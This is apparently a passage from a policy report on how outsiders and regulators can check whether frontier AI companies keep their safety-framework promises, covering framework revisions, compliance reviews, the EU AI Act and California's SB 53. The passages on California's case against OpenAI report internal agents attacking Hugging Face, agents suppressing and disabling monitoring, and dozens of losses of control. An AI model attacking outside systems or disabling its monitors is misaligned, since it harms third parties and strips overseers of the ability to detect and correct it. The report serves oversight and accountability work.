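A company can change a voluntary framework before the framework requires it to do anything difficult. Suppose a company promises to pause if a model reaches a certain level, then removes the promise a month before its next model reaches that level. A reviewer who compares the company's conduct with the text in force would find full compliance before and after the change, even though the promise would no longer apply when it was needed. Anthropic says it chose to restructure its framework "before we reach these higher levels".

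Smaller revisions had raised the same problem. Anthropic (2026) records that version 2.2 of its policy took effect on 14 May 2025, eight days before the company released Opus 4 under ASL-3. The revision excluded sophisticated insiders from the threats that the ASL-3 security standard must cover, meaning employees who have or can request access to the systems that process model weights. The previous version had explicitly excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state. Anyone who checked Anthropic's security on launch day would have had to use the narrower standard.

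Two months earlier, in version 2.1, Anthropic had dropped a commitment to define the tests for each safety level by the time it developed models at the level below. Under the old rule, the company would have needed tests for ASL-4 by the time it had an ASL-3 model. A forum post published around the launch of Opus 4, *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments*, shows that critics were worried about weakened promises nine months before version 3.0.

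Revisions can also follow a breach. In October 2024, Anthropic disclosed that it had completed one set of evaluations three days after its three-month deadline. The new version of its framework extended the interval to six months. The delay was trivial, and Anthropic deserves some credit for reporting it. But a count of breaches of the current rule would fall after the change even if the company tested its models less often.

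The case for revising frameworks is also strong. Anthropic said the three-month deadline had led its staff to run tests frequently when they could have been improving them. Tests also go out of date, as the virology questions with images did once ordinary models beat the experts. Companies that could never correct a mistake in a framework would probably promise much less.

Outsiders can learn from the reasons a company gives for changing its framework. Anthropic justified excluding sophisticated insiders by arguing that the biological threats it had in mind require many people to have access to an unguarded model, which is more likely to happen through a universal jailbreak than through theft. That is open to dispute, since a thief could publish the weights for anyone to use, but it is an argument that the protection was less necessary. Anthropic's main reasons for version 3.0 concern competitors,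 politics and feasibility, and it does not argue that the models it once promised to hold back have become less dangerous.

Anthropic keeps old versions of its framework online and publishes marked-up copies of many changes, which makes versions easier to compare. Its board must approve each revision after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, but the framework requires no waiting period before a revision takes effect. In version 2.2, Anthropic promised to publish changes before they took effect, while version 3.0 allows it to publish them on the same day.

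Not every later revision of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) weakened it. Version 3.2, in April 2026, gave the trust the power to request outside reviews and approve the reviewers. Version 3.1 had clarified that the threshold for accelerating AI research means a doubling in the rate of AI progress, not in researchers' productivity. That is presumably harder to reach, because progress also depends on computing power. By 8 July, the policy had reached version 3.4.

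### A release under the new framework

In September 2026, Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 5.5, a faster and cheaper companion to Opus 5.5. The company's Transparency Hub, a website that summarises its models, briefly describes the model's abilities, tests and safeguards and refers readers to the system card for more (Anthropic, 2026). In May 2025, Anthropic could state its decision on each model in one line, assigning ASL-3 to Opus 4 and ASL-2 to Sonnet 4. It still uses these levels for its current safeguards, but its new framework puts the main argument about risk in the Risk Report, which covers all its public models together.

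Version 3.0 requires a separate discussion of a new public model only if the model is significantly more capable than any in the latest Risk Report, and version 3.3 later adjusted the rules for these discussions. A cheaper companion to an existing model may therefore not need a separate discussion. Readers may have to combine the system card, the latest Risk Report and the framework version then in force to follow the reasoning behind a release.

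OpenAI still assigns a named level to each major model. In September, for example, it announced that Astra had reached Critical for cybersecurity. Named levels make it easier to check whether the company took the step its framework prescribes. Anthropic's format gives it more room to explain why it considers a risk acceptable, but sets fewer fixed consequences that outsiders can hold the company to.

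## What outside reviewers and regulators can check

Outsiders with only public documents can confirm very little of what a company promises in its framework. Reviewers with confidential access could confirm much more, but no company appears to have published a review of whether it follows its whole framework. Officials in California and the European Union gained powers in 2026 to demand evidence or punish breaches, but had made little visible use of them by December. California's one large case, against OpenAI, relies on older laws.

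### Five promises and the evidence for them

Most frameworks include some version of the five promises in the table below. The column on confidential evidence draws on *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams and colleagues, 2025), a GovAI-led proposal that lists the records a reviewer could examine and rates how confidential each one is. Only the company has those records unless it agrees to show them to a reviewer.

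| Promise | Public evidence | Evidence a reviewer could see under an agreement | What could remain uncertain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run evaluations on time | Release date and results in the system card | Internal reports and logs that date each test | Whether testers drew out the model's full ability |
| Judge correctly whether a model has crossed a threshold | Summary scores and the company's conclusion | Full results, threat models, the reviewer's own tests | Whether the tests match the real danger |
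| Secure the model weights | Certificates for general security standards | Access records, security design, trial break-ins | Whether someone has already copied the weights |
| Put mitigations in place | Filters on public models, which anyone can try to defeat | Monitoring systems, safeguards on internal models | How much misuse the monitoring misses |
| Have the named body make the decision | The company's statement that it did | Minutes, approval emails, interviews | Whether the body had a real choice |

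Outsiders often can't tell whether an evaluation was done on time, because they don't know when it was due. Under version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, for instance, a quadrupling of effective compute could trigger a new round, but nobody outside the company could observe that increase. Anthropic's three-day delay in 2024 is public knowledge only because Anthropic reported it. A reviewer with dated internal reports could quickly check for delays by comparing the date a test was due with the date it was done.

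A reviewer could also find out fairly easily who made a decision. Homewood and colleagues rate board minutes and approval emails as moderately confidential, and reading them takes no AI expertise. For example, these records would show whether OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group received a Capabilities Report before a launch and what the group recommended, but they might not show whether executives had already decided on the launch date.

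Whether a model has crossed a threshold is harder to check, because even a reviewer with full access would have only the evidence the company had. A reviewer of the Claude Opus 4 decision could have confirmed that Anthropic ran its planning trial, applied its stated limits and recorded its reasons, but the trial's result would still have been too imprecise to show which side of the limit the model was on. Running more tests might help, but that is closer to repeating the evaluation than to checking whether the company kept a promise.

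Anthropic's public certificate for ISO 27001, an information security standard, shows that the company manages security in an orderly way, but not that it could stop the attackers described in its framework. A reviewer could examine access records and hire specialists to attempt a break-in, but could not rule out an earlier theft, because copying a model's weights leaves the originals in place.

Filters on a public model are the only safeguard that anyone can test without special access. Outsiders can't see the safeguards on models that a company uses only internally. According to the California Attorney General, OpenAI has said it learned that its agents had attacked Hugging Face only when Hugging Face told it, days later. Until then, Hugging Face had better evidence than OpenAI about whether OpenAI's containment was working.

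Reviewers also depend on records that the models may be able to affect. According to the lawsuit described in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026), OpenAI reported in October 2026 that agents it used internally could suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. A reviewer who found no alerts in such a system would first have to confirm that the monitor had been running.

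### Voluntary reports to the OECD

The largest voluntary disclosure effort so far is the Hiroshima reporting framework, which the OECD launched in February 2025. Participating organisations describe how their practices compare with a G7 code of conduct for developers of advanced AI. The OECD's *How are AI developers managing risks?* analyses submissions from 20 organisations and calls its findings preliminary.

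This analysis is the basis for the second key update's finding that few organisations disclosed their full methods or systematically checked their controls against real outcomes. The OECD (2025) was more positive in its announcement, crediting leading developers with "significant steps" towards more secure systems and with increasingly sophisticated ways of testing them. Both can be true, because a company can improve its tests without showing outsiders how they work.

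Because the check against outcomes is missing, a reader knows only that a control exists. Suppose a company's documents say that staff review every suspicious account within a day. Checking that control against outcomes would mean sampling flagged accounts, measuring how long the reviews took, and finding out whether the users did any harm in the meantime.

However, the study is weak evidence about the twelve companies with frameworks, because its participants included telecommunications firms, advisory companies and educational institutions as well as Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. The form may also partly explain the gaps. Hersey (2025), in *A hint of an AI 'Brussels effect'?*, reports that the answers varied widely, in part because the reporting tool was unstructured, so a company that left out its methods may not have been clearly asked about them.

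The OECD has since released a second version, described in its *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework*, with structured questions on topics such as risk assessment and incident reporting. This should make later answers easier to compare, but organisations will still be reporting on themselves.

### How a compliance review would work

In a third-party compliance review, an independent body with access to internal evidence assesses whether a company follows its own framework. Homewood and colleagues distinguish this from an adequacy review, which assesses whether the framework and the company's implementation of it are good enough for the risk.

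The reviewer's first problem is vague wording. For example, a commitment to "solicit internal and external feedback on the capabilities report" doesn't specify how much feedback is enough. The reviewer can grade such sentences as they stand, which takes little effort but leaves a lot to interpretation. Alternatively, the company can translate each commitment into controls, which are specific practices that a reviewer can mark as present or absent. In an example from Homewood and colleagues, the controls for keeping a safety case accurate after deployment might include two named staff members who monitor it, a quarterly review of the threat model, and a meeting after each release.

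The reviewer then tests a random sample of controls. A larger sample gives stronger evidence. If 5% of a company's controls don't work and the reviewer tests 20, there is about a 36% chance of finding nothing wrong (0.95²⁰). With 60 tests, the chance falls to about 5%. The company, or a firm it hires, designs the controls and could make them easy to satisfy. A careful reviewer would compare the controls with the framework before testing any.

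Another method grades how well developed a process is on a five-level scale. If a company has promised to forecast when models will reach a threshold, the lowest level means it does little or no forecasting. The third level, which is often the target, means it makes forecasts consistently and uses them in its decisions. Managers can use the grades to see what to improve, but the scale fits poorly with promises that a company either keeps or breaks, such as a promise not to release a model.

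### Who could do the reviewing

No existing type of firm is obviously suited to reviewing whether companies comply with their safety frameworks. Homewood and colleagues rate the four largest accounting firms low on knowledge of AI but high on everything else. Specialist evaluators such as METR and Apollo Research know frontier AI well but had never carried out a compliance review when the paper was written. The paper proposes combining the two, although shared responsibility can make it unclear who is accountable for a mistake.

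It is also hard for a reviewer to be independent when the company chooses and pays it. An auditor that wants to keep a large client has a reason to be lenient, though it also has a reputation to protect. Homewood and colleagues advise against using a reviewer that sells the company other services, including model evaluations. That would exclude some obvious candidates. Deloitte, for example, graded the planning trial for Claude Opus 4, so it would be an awkward choice to review whether Anthropic handled that trial properly.

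The paper describes a range of reviews that a company can choose from. In the minimal version, an accounting firm reads high-level documents such as organisation charts and minutes, the company announces only that a review took place, and the findings don't delay any of the company's actions. In the most thorough version, accountants and technical experts examine logs and test systems every year, the public gets a summary, and the company holds back certain actions until it complies in key areas. The minimal version might help the board, but it would tell the public almost nothing, because a company could announce the review even if it had failed.

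### Reviews promised and carried out

Anthropic and G42 had both committed to compliance reviews by May 2025, but neither appears to have published findings by December 2026. Reviews may still have taken place confidentially. Homewood and colleagues discuss this as one option, and nuclear operators already review each other's plants this way.

Anthropic's current policy also provides for outside review of its Risk Reports, and has a section on how Anthropic selects reviewers, what access they get and what their review contains. But the requirement is narrow. GovAI explains that in version 3.0 it applied only when a model was "highly capable" and Anthropic judged that it had significantly redacted the report. Because reviewers assess a report on risk, their review is at least partly an adequacy review. The public could learn from it whether the redactions hide something important without learning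 whether Anthropic ran every test on time.

The investigation of the Hugging Face attack by METR and Redwood Research is probably the closest thing to an outside review of a company's conduct. Responding to California's lawsuit, an OpenAI spokesperson cited the publication of "detailed technical and independent reports" as part of what Boone describes as the company's defence. But METR and Redwood had agreed to leave OpenAI's safeguards out of their assessment, so they couldn't say whether the company had kept its promises about those safeguards.

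### What the law requires

Three arrangements now bear on the frameworks, and they differ in who gets to see the evidence.

| | EU AI Act and its Code of Practice | California's SB 53 | US federal arrangement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who it covers | Providers of general-purpose AI models in the EU, with extra duties where a model may pose systemic risk | Developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ operations; those with over $500 million in yearly revenue must have a framework | Developers of "covered frontier models" who agree to take part |
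| What officials receive | Under the Code: the framework, a report on each model, and reports of serious incidents | Reports of critical incidents and summaries of risk assessments | Access to a model for up to 30 days before release |
| What the public receives | Summaries, where they are needed to deal with the risk | The framework and a report with each new model | Nothing that the order requires |
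| Maximum penalty | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | None in the order |
| Position in December 2026 | Enforcement powers for four months | In force since 1 January; no known penalty | In use, with unpublished terms |

In Europe, companies don't have to sign the Code of Practice and may show in other ways that they comply with the AI Act, as artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains. When the Code came out in 2025, Meta declined to sign it and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Companies that follow that chapter must also assess each year whether they have adhered to their own frameworks and give the result to the AI Office, the European Commission's enforcement body. Of the three arrangements, this self-assessment comes closest to a regular compliance review.

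Since 2 August 2026, the AI Office has been able to enforce these rules by requesting information, evaluating models and ordering recalls. According to AlgeriaTech's *Why 2 August 2026 Is the Real GPAI Deadline*, the maximum fine also applies to a company that supplies misleading information when the office asks for it. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* reports that the office has opened a confidential channel for whistleblowers and can call on a panel of 60 independent experts. Four months is too short to show how willing the office will be to use its powers against a large company.

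California relies more on publication. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster (2025), a large developer's central duty is to write, implement, comply with and publish a framework, and to review it at least once a year. If the company materially changes the framework, it must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days. It may redact published documents to protect trade secrets or security, but it must keep the full text for five years. An investigator could later compare what the company told the public with what it knew.

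Companies also send California's Office of Emergency Services summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, every three months or on another reasonable schedule (National Law Review, *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks*, 2026). The law firm McGuireWoods (2025) notes that only the attorney general can enforce the act and that false or misleading statements count as violations. The act excuses statements that were reasonable at the time and made in good faith.

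Fines can be much larger in Europe than in California. A company with €20 billion in yearly turnover could be fined up to €600 million in Europe, while the three violations that the Midas Project alleged against OpenAI in September would bring fines of at most $3 million in California. That is a small sum for a leading AI company, so the Californian law probably deters more through publicity and investigation than through fines.

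### What California's first large case revealed

The first prominent test of the reporting rules went badly. Companies must report a critical incident within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if it threatens imminent death or serious injury. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53* lists what counts as a critical incident, including loss of control of a model that results in injury or major property damage. State officials said the Hugging Face attack did not meet the reporting threshold (Pho, 2026, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*). Hundreds of agents spent about two and a half days attacking another company, but evidently did not cause the kind of harm the law covers.

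A company has a separate duty to follow its published framework, so an incident it does not have to report could still involve a breach of that duty. California opened a formal investigation in August and served a further demand for evidence on 29 September, according to the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026). The caption of the lawsuit that followed does not cite SB 53.

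Even so, the investigation led OpenAI to admit more than 80 losses of control to the California Attorney General, which years of voluntary disclosure had not done. The state's complaint says OpenAI refused to give details of all the incidents it knew about. OpenAI says it has engaged constructively and will continue to share information. If the state's account is accurate, a reviewer without legal powers is unlikely to learn more unless the company wants the review.

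### US government access before release

The federal arrangement began on 2 June 2026, when President Trump signed an executive order. According to the Al Habtoor Research Centre, the order asks companies to give the government access to their most advanced models before release and states that it creates no mandatory licence. An earlier draft had allowed 90 days for this. Lawfare reports that the order gives the work to the security establishment instead of the civilian standards office that previously evaluated frontier models for the government.

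The government soon went further than the order. On 12 June it imposed export controls on Anthropic's two most advanced models, which PYMNTS identifies as Mythos 5 and Fable, and Anthropic could not offer them again until July. Later that month OpenAI at first limited GPT-5.6 to organisations that the government had vetted. RANE (2026), a risk analysis company, quotes OpenAI as saying it did not want such a process to become "the long-term default".

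Commentators disagree about whether this amounts to licensing. Just Security argues that the president could not lawfully impose a licensing system without a statute, and the order cites none. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that companies have little real choice. It also reports that the administration finalised its terms in early August but declined to publish them.

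The arrangement offers little to someone who wants to know whether a company follows its framework. Government testers may be able to repeat a company's evaluations and find a dangerous ability that the company missed. They can also delay a model that the company's framework would allow it to release. But their job under the order doesn't include checking whether the company tested on time or whether the right committee approved the release, and the public doesn't see their findings.

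In June, Saif Khan, a former Biden administration adviser quoted by PYMNTS, called the approval process "opaque, almost vibes-based". The administration has since settled its terms, but secrecy has kept outsiders from knowing whether the process has improved.

### Following a framework and having a good one

SB 53 requires a large developer to address certain subjects in its framework, including thresholds, mitigations and the security of weights, but mostly lets the company decide what to promise on each. A company that promises to test its models every three months breaks the law if it is a week late. Another company that promises to test "periodically" can probably test once a year without breaking the law, although it tests a quarter as often.

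Homewood and colleagues suggest that companies replace phrases such as "may also solicit" outside advice with a statement of when they will solicit it, because a reviewer can check that. But under SB 53, the specific statement exposes a company to a penalty that the vague one would not, which gives companies a reason to write vaguely.

In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz asks whether Anthropic's 2026 rewrite labelled many of the company's plans as public goals rather than commitments so that it would not violate SB 53 or New York's similar law. Anthropic gave different reasons, but the laws create that incentive whatever the company intended.

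European law comes closer to requiring a good framework. The AI Act itself requires providers of the riskiest models to assess and reduce systemic risk, so the AI Office could in principle object to a weak framework even if the company had followed it perfectly. Proving that the framework is weak would be difficult, because under the Code companies propose and justify their own criteria for acceptable risk. To overrule a company, officials would need to defend a scientific judgement about danger, whereas a Californian prosecutor could point to a commitment the company had broken.

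*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report whose lead writer was Scott Singer, defends the Californian approach as a first step. It argues that companies know most about the technology, so the state should let them design their own practices, require them to disclose the evidence, and then verify what they say. The evidence would help lawmakers write better rules later. This is a good reason to accept weak requirements for a while, but only if verification happens. The report says California needs a stronger system for evaluation and assessment, and fuller reporting of serious incidents.

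### Objections to outside checks

Security is the strongest objection to letting outsiders in. A reviewer who learns how a company protects its weights becomes another person a thief could bribe or hack. Homewood and colleagues cite a study that found 247 security incidents caused by third parties at public companies between 2000 and 2020. They reply that banks and cloud providers accept such reviews and limit the danger by vetting reviewers, recording which files they open and making them read sensitive papers in a secure room. Reviewers may also find weaknesses before an attacker does. The reply seems convincing for minutes and test logs, which would let reviewers answer many questions about whether a company follows its framework. It is weaker for the weights, and Homewood and colleagues concede that safe access to those needs better technology.

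Companies may also object that disclosure would reveal trade secrets. xAI made this argument against a separate Californian law, which covers training data, saying that its datasets are valuable "precisely because they are not public", according to Bloomberg Government's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025). That is a reasonable concern about publication, but it is a much weaker objection to a confidential review, or to a public statement of whether a company completed its tests on time, which gives a competitor nothing to copy.

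The largest companies can afford a review more easily than a start-up such as Magic, because some of the cost is the same whatever the review's scope. A company can save money by checking itself first, by appointing one person to deal with the reviewer, or by choosing a minimal review, which provides little assurance.

The shortage of experts is harder to solve. Few people understand both frontier models and auditing, and many of them work for AI companies or may soon do so. Companies, reviewers and governments all recruit from this small group. Since working on *Trust but Verify*, one contributor has joined Anthropic, another has joined OpenAI, and a third has joined the Californian office that receives incident reports. Such moves don't discredit anyone's work, and regulators need people with this knowledge.

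A less obvious objection is that honest reviews create legal risk for companies. If a reviewer tells a company about a serious risk and the company does nothing, a court may later treat the report as proof of negligence. California's lawsuit, which accuses OpenAI of continuing despite evidence that its safeguards were insufficient, will presumably make company lawyers more cautious. Homewood and colleagues point out that a law firm could carry out the review under legal privilege, which would protect the findings from disclosure. But this would also keep the findings from the public, which defeats much of the purpose of an outside review.

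Other companies also have an interest in the findings, because Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all make some of their commitments depend on what competitors do. They currently have to judge those competitors largely from public documents. Credible compliance reviews would give them better evidence, and might make it harder to use competitors' conduct as an excuse for going ahead.

### The report's caution in December 2026

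Outside assessments of compliance are still limited, as the second edition warned. The main reason is now the lack of standardised audits, whereas it used to be that the frameworks were new. Neither the EU Code nor SB 53 has produced a common method for independent auditors to follow, and the companies that promised compliance reviews have published no results.

Public information has improved a little. Large developers in California must now publish a framework and give reasons for changing it. California and EU officials can learn things that the public can't, but they have no general duty to announce a finding that a company has followed its framework. McGuireWoods notes that California's emergency office will publish anonymised, aggregated summaries of incidents each year from 2027. Readers may learn how often developers lose control of their models, but not which companies did or whether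 those companies had kept their promises.
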